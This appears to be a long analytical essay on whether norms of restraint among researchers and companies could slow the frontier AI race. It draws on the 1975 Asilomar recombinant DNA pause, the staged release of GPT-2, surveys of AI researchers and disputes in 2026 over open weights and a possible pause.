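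Suppose that 80 of the 100 researchers in a field would support delaying a doubtful release if at least half of their colleagues did too. They see companies releasing models and hear colleagues praising them, so each guesses that only 30 would support a delay. All 80 keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation of the guess. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Pluralistic ignorance and alcohol use on campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993) found that Princeton students thought they were less comfortable with campus drinking habits than the average student was. The postdoctoral researcher and the professor who hid their AI safety work from each other had made the same kind of mistake.

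An anonymous survey could correct the researchers' pessimism by showing them that 80 would actually support a delay. But a survey helps only if the pessimism is mistaken. If just 40 would support a delay, publishing that figure would confirm that the norm lacked the support it needed.

Restraint is also hard to see. Bicchieri points out that when a norm forbids something, outsiders usually can't tell whether people avoid it because of the norm or for some other reason. If Birch, the other team, releases nothing for three months, Alder may not know whether Birch is being careful or its model isn't working yet. Researchers tend to become too pessimistic about one another because they notice corner-cutting when it leads to an accident but can overlook care for years.

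### How a minority can change a convention

If expectations hold a bad convention in place, a small group might overturn it by behaving differently until others begin to expect the new behaviour. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large the group must be. Earlier estimates had ranged from 10% to 40% of a population.

In one experiment, 194 people recruited online played a naming game in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. If the names matched, both earned money, and if not, both lost some. Players then switched partners. They saw only their own results and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

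The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. They ran five pairs of groups, with confederates making up less than 25% of one group in each pair and at least 25% of the other. All five smaller minorities failed. On average, only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end, and those who had switched tended to switch back. All five larger minorities won over most of their group. With confederates at 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% adopted the new name, and at 31% everyone did. In one pair, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

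A quarter of the group can change the name used by the other three quarters, even though each player only wants to match the next partner, because players rely on a short memory of past encounters. Centola and colleagues found that players behaved as if they chose whichever name had worked best in their last 9 to 13 encounters. If a player remembers 12 encounters and only the confederates use the new name, the player has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having met it in most of those encounters when confederates make up 15% of the group. At 25%, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches then exposes others to the new name, and above a certain point this leads to further switching.

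Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold rises when people have longer memories, and rises slightly when they are attached to the old convention. A more basic problem with applying the figure to AI companies is that the players' money depended only on matching names. Neither name was worth more than the other, and nobody could profit by using the old name on a partner who had switched. In Bicchieri's terms, the groups were changing a convention, whereas restraint in a race needs a social norm that works against self-interest.

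How confident a real developer must be that others will show restraint depends on its payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers committed to restraint would only add to the number of careful rivals it could take customers from. A mistaken guess also cost one round's pay in the experiment, but it would cost Alder three months of sales.

The result fits individual researchers better than companies. Researchers number in the thousands and meet repeatedly, and many of their habits, such as which tests a respectable paper should report, bring rewards mainly when others share them. A committed quarter of researchers might well change such habits, but possibly for the worse, since nothing in the experiment favours the better convention.

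### The biologists' pause

Molecular biologists established a norm of restraint in 1974, at some sacrifice. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The history begins with an experiment that one laboratory gave up. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that in 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about plans to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that Berg was annoyed and disbelieving but consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

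Two years later, Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier way of joining DNA. Those present voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974, it published Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, usually known as the Berg letter. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

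- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other hosts.

The letter also urged caution with other animal DNA, and called for safety guidelines and an international meeting early the next year. Its 11 signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research might suffer. Many scientists protested. Yet the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the pause, although nobody could enforce it.

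The letter met Bicchieri's conditions unusually well. It described the forbidden experiments precisely enough for biologists to tell whether a project was included. It appeared in leading journals, so every laboratory knew that the others had read it. The signatories included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own work had made the experiments possible and who were giving up work they could have done first. The signatories also asked for little, since the list of experiments was short and the promised meeting was only seven months away. Grace reports that they kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

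About 150 scientists came to that meeting, held at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. The organisers' summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), let most work resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
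|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes |
| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Most DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, in the safest available host |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened organisms | Genes from animal viruses |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Making highly virulent human germs resistant to more drugs |

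The most original precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and so would do little harm if they escaped. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs and large-scale work on potentially harmful products.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these proposals into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The norm had begun without enforcement, but following the guidelines was now a condition of NIH funding, which paid for most of the research. The NIH started relaxing the rules in late 1978, when new discoveries suggested that the risks were lower than scientists had feared.

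### What made the pause possible

Grace wrote the study with AI in mind and lists several conditions that seem to have helped. The dominant funder cooperated. The field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees thought made a voluntary consensus easier. Biologists also feared that legislators would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained who might be liable if someone was harmed. His talk frightened the audience, and Grace reports that it encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. So the culture of restraint formed under the threat of law, which complicates any claim that culture must come before law.

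Commercial interest was also low at first, according to Grace, but Yi shows it was already growing. In November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on basic recombinant DNA techniques, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Both had signed the letter asking others to stop. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, wrote that there was concern about how the university's motives would look if it sought a patent while telling others to "go slow". Cohen insisted he would not profit personally.

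Few of the biologists at Asilomar knew about the patent. Robert Helling, a co-author of the underlying research, asked Cohen about it there and later recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that Berg had been horrified to learn of the patent a few weeks earlier, and that the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick if the news had come out. If Cobb is right, the agreement depended partly on what the participants didn't know about one another. Trust of that kind can be enough for a short pause but is a poor basis for a lasting norm.

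The norm came under strain once the race for a product began, with several groups competing to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977, as Yi describes, Axel Ullrich of the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently by mistake. The scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results and destroyed them only later. The university investigated after rumours reached the press. By then, the norm had reversed, at least in Boyer's laboratory. An observer who spent about three months there wrote that among the young researchers racing for the gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

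Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, found a legal way around the restrictions. Cloning the natural human gene would have required a P4 laboratory, so Boyer arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. The company won the race in 1978. Its approach also served the purpose of the rules, which was to keep unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA out of live bacteria. When a restriction leaves a safer route open, competition can lead researchers to take it.

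Companies also behaved better than many people had feared. Although they were free to ignore the guidelines, Grace found that they apparently always followed them, and more rigorously than most academic laboratories. They had more money for safety and strong reasons to comply. Commercial interest therefore doesn't always destroy a norm. It matters whether complying would make a company lose to its competitors, which would hurt it much more than installing an airlock it can afford.

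Like the biologists of 1974, frontier AI developers are few. But they have no equivalent of the NIH, since private investors fund most of their work, and their commercial race is already well under way. The biologists gave up a few experiments for seven months, whereas an AI company that paused might be holding back its main product with no agreed date for resuming.

### Disputes over Asilomar

People remember the conference in three conflicting ways, according to Luis Campos, a historian who was the lead organiser of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 (Rice Magazine, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Some see it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of science and others as an elite's attempt to escape regulation.

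James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, was an early champion of the second view. He signed the Berg letter but, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, came to regret it and campaigned against regulating the research. Events partly support his view, since the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. For the same reason, we can't tell from the episode whether the precautions would have worked against a real threat. Grace doubts that the conference would have stopped much of the science even if it had looked dangerous, because so many attendees wanted to continue. Scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

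The organisers also limited who took part and what they could discuss. David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and weapons. The organisers did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the technology. Berg and Baltimore later said that keeping to scientific questions had made agreement possible. They may be right, but it also left important risks undiscussed. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme that had recently begun. They could discuss laboratory safety without revealing anything about the programme.

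Even the consensus is in doubt. The organisers had not planned a vote, but participants insisted on one and supported the proposals overwhelmingly. Cohen and Boyer later said the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to speak or vote as they believed. If so, pluralistic ignorance worked in favour of restraint, because each doubter thought that few others had doubts. A norm supported in this way could collapse quickly once someone objected in public and suffered nothing for it.

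Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that the approach won scientists public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. Even at the time, the public did not leave the matter to scientists. The National Library of Medicine states that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but Grace records that the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Scheffler found in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that local regulation around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry there instead of hindering it. The industry did well while self-regulation and law developed together.

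### GPT-2 and the attempt to change publication norms

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It wrote unusually fluent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so the company at first released only a version about one twelfth the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped it would start a discussion of when researchers should hold back their results.

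Many researchers objected that the danger was exaggerated and that they couldn't check OpenAI's results without the model. Others set out to copy it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had done so and would publish his version, but then decided not to. He reasoned that someone would eventually build an especially dangerous system, even if GPT-2 was not one, and that developers would need a habit of respecting one another's caution before then. This is almost exactly the conditional reasoning that Bicchieri describes. But in August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy. They estimated that making one would cost about $50,000, and argued that withholding a model that so many people could reproduce gave little protection.

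OpenAI's example was probably weaker because it had acted alone. The Berg letter came from scientists at several institutions and specified what everyone should stop doing. OpenAI withheld one of its own models, and there was no agreed test for which future models to withhold. Other researchers had no reason to expect most of their peers to follow OpenAI's example, and many didn't think they should follow it themselves. Still, the staged release gave OpenAI and its academic partners nine months to study possible misuse, which didn't depend on anyone else's cooperation.

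Institutions that might have turned the experiment into a norm already existed. In 2017, Martina Kunz of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had pointed Conn to the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups that aimed to develop and share good practice. Staff from the partnership joined people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain at a meeting in San Francisco in June 2019. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence* records two proposals from the meeting, that the partnership consider a service to look for harmful uses of new research and that papers include a section on unintended consequences. The partnership published recommendations on responsible publication in 2021 but had no power to enforce them.

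### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had some power over researchers because their careers depend partly on getting papers accepted there. For its 2020 meeting, it required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. But the organisers said that reviewers would not reject a paper because of the statement alone, and that researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences.

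Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Researchers had discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, and varied in how specific and certain they were. Some suggested ways to reduce the harm. The exercise therefore led some researchers to write about consequences that a technical paper would normally omit, but it could not show whether any of them changed or abandoned a project as a result.

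In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether authors have discussed possible negative effects on society, and they can answer no. Ashurst and colleagues, who collected all the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear expectations and open discussion.

The NIH guidelines told biologists what they had to do before starting an experiment and put their funding at risk if they didn't. NeurIPS, by contrast, asked for a paragraph after the work was finished, with almost no consequences if it was poor. An author could comply fully without expecting anyone, including themselves, to act differently. Stricter conference rules would also have had little influence over the leading companies, which can announce their most important models on their own websites.

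### How open publication declined

Companies had good reasons to follow the norm of open publication that Shahar Avin praised in 2017. It helped them recruit and let them build on one another's discoveries before there was much money to be made from them. When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing but that sharing safety research would become more important.

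The change became clear in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. In May 2023, the Washington Post reported that Google, which had published much of the research behind its rivals' products, would now share papers only after turning the work into products. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic.

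AI developers averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and others use to score how much companies disclose. Part of the fall may reflect the 2025 edition's new criteria and additional companies. According to Gan, companies were still publishing late and selectively in 2026.

Safety and commercial interest both favoured secrecy, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. A developer may sincerely believe that publishing how it trained a powerful model is dangerous, but it would have reason to adopt that belief even if it were false. The exceptions suggest that commercial interest mattered a great deal. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model along with an account of its training. A company trying to catch up can use openness to gain users and prestige that a leader no longer needs.

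Bicchieri's distinction helps explain why the norm gave way so easily. Much of the openness of 2017 was closer to a convention than a social norm, because it mostly suited the companies' interests and had rarely required a sacrifice. When those interests changed, few people at the leading companies seem to have felt bound by it. Each company that stopped sharing its research also made openness less attractive to the others, who would be giving their discoveries to a rival that offered nothing back. Researchers had the bargaining power that Avin described, but not enough of them used it to keep their employers open. A norm of restraint starts from a weaker position because it conflicts with commercial interest from the beginning.

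The decline in publishing also makes a norm of restraint harder to establish. Published papers once let researchers see roughly what other laboratories were building and how carefully. Much of that work now stays private until release, and Fudenberg and Koh's calculations show that a long enough delay in seeing what others are doing can undo an agreement to hold back.

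## Why a field made of many communities changes slowly

When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they found no equivalent of the medical register that a survey of doctors can start from. They instead collected the names of everyone who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories of an online archive since 2020. The resulting list of 165,226 people included engineers from other fields who used AI as a tool and social scientists who studied it.

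This supports Patrick Lin's remark to Conn that there was no single AI community. But a field with unclear boundaries can still share norms. A norm of restraint depends more on whether researchers agree about the dangers, what a careful developer should do, and whom to trust.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Results from earlier surveys are more mixed, partly because the questions and respondents differed.

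### What specialists in AI risk think about the race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

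Experts rated competitive dynamics as the most severe risk, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). On average, they put the chance that the race would cause a catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, the figure dropped to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. The experts therefore seem to think the race can be made less dangerous. But they had to imagine those efforts for themselves, and the size of the drop may partly reflect the high starting figure.

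The experts agreed most clearly about responsibility. For nearly every risk, they rated both general-purpose AI developers and governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Ratings of who was exposed to each risk reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

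The experts agreed much less about how likely a catastrophe was. When each named three top concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. A norm about who should act can form despite this disagreement, but it will be harder to agree on how much to give up.

The panel may also have been more worried than the field as a whole. Some members volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer surveys about AI risk may be unusually concerned about it.

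### What the wider field thinks

O'Donovan and colleagues asked their much broader group, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and another 4% named keeping AI under control. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies, so working for a company that sells AI doesn't explain why so few named it.

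Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered one version of the question gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Yet 68% of researchers in the survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

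These results are compatible, since someone can worry most about fraud and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. But each survey asked the question that suited its designers, and the surveys that researchers might use to learn what their colleagues think have become part of the dispute. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way Grace and colleagues framed their survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind that survey focuses on existential risk. O'Donovan's group, who study the social side of technology, concluded that policymakers should work on present concerns rather than speculate about future ones.

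| Survey | When | Whose answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6%, counting everyone who started |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI conferences and journals | about 15% |
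| Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | September–October 2019 | 524 authors at two leading conferences | 17% |

The response rates are low enough for a motivated minority to affect the results. The difference between 3% in 2024 and more than half in 2026 also doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because one survey asked about their greatest worry and the other asked about the pace of development.

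Support for more safety work is steadier. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety higher priority. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found broad agreement on this but disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better. Researchers who take very powerful AI seriously don't necessarily favour restraint. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to worry most about existential risk or control, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

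Zhang and colleagues also asked whom researchers trusted to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the Partnership on AI 1.89. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other technology companies. Researchers in the United States gave their own military 0.73, about half the score it received from the American public. Zhang and colleagues noted that the most trusted bodies had little power over AI development. This is a problem for anyone hoping that trust will lead developers to cooperate.

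### Safety and ethics as separate communities

Even researchers who want AI developers to take more care belong to two largely separate groups. AI safety researchers work mainly on loss of control, deceptive systems and catastrophe, while AI ethics researchers work mainly on discrimination, lack of accountability and other harms to people today.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held from 2020 to 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. By their keyword count, 45% of these were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics and 9.5% about both. Among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links connected people in the same category,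 far more than chance would produce.

Part of that figure comes from the method, because writing a safety paper together makes both people more likely to count as safety authors. The groups are separate, but 51% of the authors had used keywords from both fields, so many individuals have at least some contact with the other side's subject. Co-authorship also can't show whether researchers read each other's work.

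Roytburg and Miller warn that the connection between safety and ethics research depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. But the figure was still 53% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration would exist in any co-authorship network where a few people write very many papers. Chains of up to five links connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is a better sign of separation.

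Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers, and engineers generally, say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller cite as common ground the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other prominent ethics researchers criticised the letter for dwelling on hypothetical risks.

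The split between safety and ethics researchers makes it easier for a company to quote whichever group approves of it. Suppose Alder tests its model thoroughly for help with biological weapons but not for bias in hiring. Safety researchers may praise it as a careful developer while ethics researchers call it reckless, and Alder can quote the praise. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that would require a model to resist misuse and treat groups fairly at the same time, and joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields. With common tests, researchers in both fields could at least object to the same breaches.

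### Two ideas of responsible release

Some divisions persist because each side sees its own practice as the responsible one. The dispute over open-weight models is the sharpest example. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who can download them can run, study and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards.

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes an exchange of letters in July 2026. On 24 July, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter defending open weights, and OpenAI signed it later. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure", and that open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards.

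Anthropic did not sign the companies' letter. In a reply three days later, Dario Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could gain more powerful AI than the United States and that criminals could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Anthropic added that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. The two sides also disagreed about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The companies called it a widely used and legitimate technique, while Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

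One norm is that a responsible developer lets others check its work, and the other is that it keeps the ability to monitor how people use a model and to withdraw it if something goes wrong. Developers can't easily satisfy both, because they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A stronger sense of duty would help in most disputes over norms, but it could make this one worse, because the more firmly each side believes in its own norm, the more clearly it sees the other side as breaking it.

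Commercial interests deepen the suspicion. Nvidia gains when more organisations run their own models, and Anthropic gains when they pay for access to a closed one. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that some American companies use open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, to save money and protect themselves from competition by frontier developers. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they give the other side an excuse to ignore it.

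Individual researchers are less divided than the letters suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model, and 59% supported review before publication for work that might do harm. Most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey wanted advanced models to be open source, though the survey didn't define the term. A rule that favours openness but makes exceptions for the most dangerous models might attract people from both sides. They would still have to agree on which models those were, and OpenAI and its critics failed to agree on whether GPT-2 was one.

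### Researchers in China and the West

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's reply to calls for a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Whether the Treasury is right depends on people in China whom most Western researchers seldom meet and whose views are poorly known. Of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey who gave a country, only 8% worked in China, and the survey was in English. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Researchers can easily keep mistaken beliefs about their colleagues in these conditions.

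Some of the barriers are official. In 2019, the IEEE briefly barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers, citing American trade restrictions. Since 2020, the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it associates with China's military. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

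Researchers also differ in which companies they trust. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in the United States trusted Chinese technology companies much less than Western ones. Those who took it in China trusted both more than the US-educated group did, with a smaller gap between Chinese and Western companies. Overall, researchers rated managing the risks of US–China competition as the least important of 13 issues, at 1.8 out of 3, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that many rated it low because they doubted that companies and governments could manage those risks.

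Scientists have tried to cross these barriers through meetings of their own. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and brought together Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell with Chinese counterparts such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In 2025, researchers from both countries also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that rivals could pursue together because each gains if the others' systems are safer.

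Such statements are evidence that Chinese scientists share Western concerns, and they give both sides the same words for what a developer should not do. But they aren't binding, and most of the best-known participants are senior academics who don't decide what a company trains. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a joint pledge by staff at leading companies. It discusses including Alibaba and DeepSeek but leaves open whether Chinese researchers would be willing or able to join. A researcher who sincerely supports a norm may be unable to say so in public, in which case rivals abroad can't count on that support. Agreements between the two governments would not depend on individual declarations.

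### Why shared habits spread slowly

Rapid growth would slow the spread of norms even if everyone were on good terms. If a field doubles every two years and nobody leaves, half of its members arrived in the last two years. If it grows from 100 people to 200 but 20 of the original 100 leave, 120 of the 200, or 60%, are newcomers.

Suppose that 80 of the first 100 people hold a norm and the field doubles every two years. To keep the share at 80% through the first doubling, 80 of the 100 newcomers must adopt the norm, one for each person who already holds it. If only half of newcomers adopt it, the share falls to 65% after two years and 57.5% after four, even though nobody has changed their mind. AI has grown at close to this pace. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, though some of that increase must come from people submitting more papers each.

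Growth can also speed up change. Newcomers have no old habits to give up, and in Centola and colleagues' model, people with short memories were easier to win over to a new convention. If universities and employers taught a norm of restraint to everyone who entered, most of the field would learn it within two years. But this requires teachers, and *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranked 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, describes a shortage of people with the necessary skills.

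Newcomers learn different things depending on which community they join. A doctoral student advances by publishing, a company engineer advances by helping to release a product, and a scholar of AI ethics may build a reputation by criticising both. Delaying a model for three months of tests could cost the engineer a bonus, give the student an interesting paper and confirm the ethicist's view that the company had been too hasty. All three might approve of caution in a survey and still disagree about what it requires.

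Researchers who change jobs can carry norms from one company to another, and friendships across companies may help rivals trust each other. But moves also sort people by their views. If 30 of Alder's 100 researchers are committed to restraint and 20 of them leave to start a more careful company, the committed share at Alder falls from 30% to 12.5%. Anthropic began in a similar way, when people worried about safety left OpenAI. Such a departure may make the original company less careful, even if the new one is careful.

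Many people also doubt the motives of those who ask for restraint. Olson describes the reaction in September 2026, when four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause. Anthropic was about to seek a $2 trillion stock market valuation while warning that AI might destroy humanity. White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought that Amodei was surely sincere but that the proposals would still help Anthropic's business. Sincerity isn't enough to dispel distrust when a proposal also benefits the person making it. The biologists who signed the Berg letter were more convincing partly because some were putting off their own experiments.

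Independent judges could help, but they face the same suspicion. Anthropic has suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an outside evaluator. Olson reports that sceptics object to financial and personal ties between the two organisations. Almost anyone who knows enough to judge frontier models has worked with the companies that build them.

AI also has no licensing body, as Lin pointed out in 2017, so a programmer expelled from a professional society can keep building AI. Each community has to enforce its own norms, and people who dislike one community's verdict can seek approval from another.

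### Whether a few companies are enough

If only a few companies can build the most capable models, a norm of restraint may need to reach only the people who work there. A quarter of the people on O'Donovan and colleagues' list would be more than 41,000, while a quarter of 1,000 frontier researchers would be 250.

Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. By the next day it had over 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A shared position had spread among the people closest to the decisions, although most of the field had not agreed on anything. Even so, no single lab could slow down alone without putting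 itself at a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The group may not stay small, either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* found that 54% of respondents expected the ability to build frontier AI to have spread to dozens of states and other organisations in 2035, while 46% expected it to remain with a few actors. Open weights and distillation both help it spread. A norm that only today's leaders share would not restrain a developer close behind them, and that developer would gain the most from their restraint.

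The leaders also depend on people outside their group. According to Olson, when the four companies endorsed a possible pause, objections from officials, investors and businesses that use open models soon ended any hope of quick action. The companies' agreement with each other had not made these groups trust them. The experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, and a private agreement among the companies would give them more reason to fear this.

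A small group is also likely to define safety according to its own concerns. People at frontier companies might agree on tests for catastrophic misuse but leave out discrimination and job loss, which worry many more of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey than extinction does. The companies also keep hiring from the wider field. If universities and smaller firms teach their people to admire speed, the frontier companies will have to persuade each new group of recruits to accept different norms, and the recruits may reasonably ask why those norms apply only to them.

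## What employees can change through letters, refusals and resignations

Frontier developers depend on researchers and engineers who are hard to replace. A company that loses part of the team training its next model may lose months, a serious setback in a close race. Shahar Avin described this bargaining power in 2017. If staff at Alder and Birch could make a careless release damaging enough to their employers, they would turn the prisoner's dilemma between the two companies into an assurance game, in which trust starts to matter.

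One engineer can rarely impose such a cost. Many engineers together could, but each of them may be afraid to go first.

### Why the first signatures are the hardest

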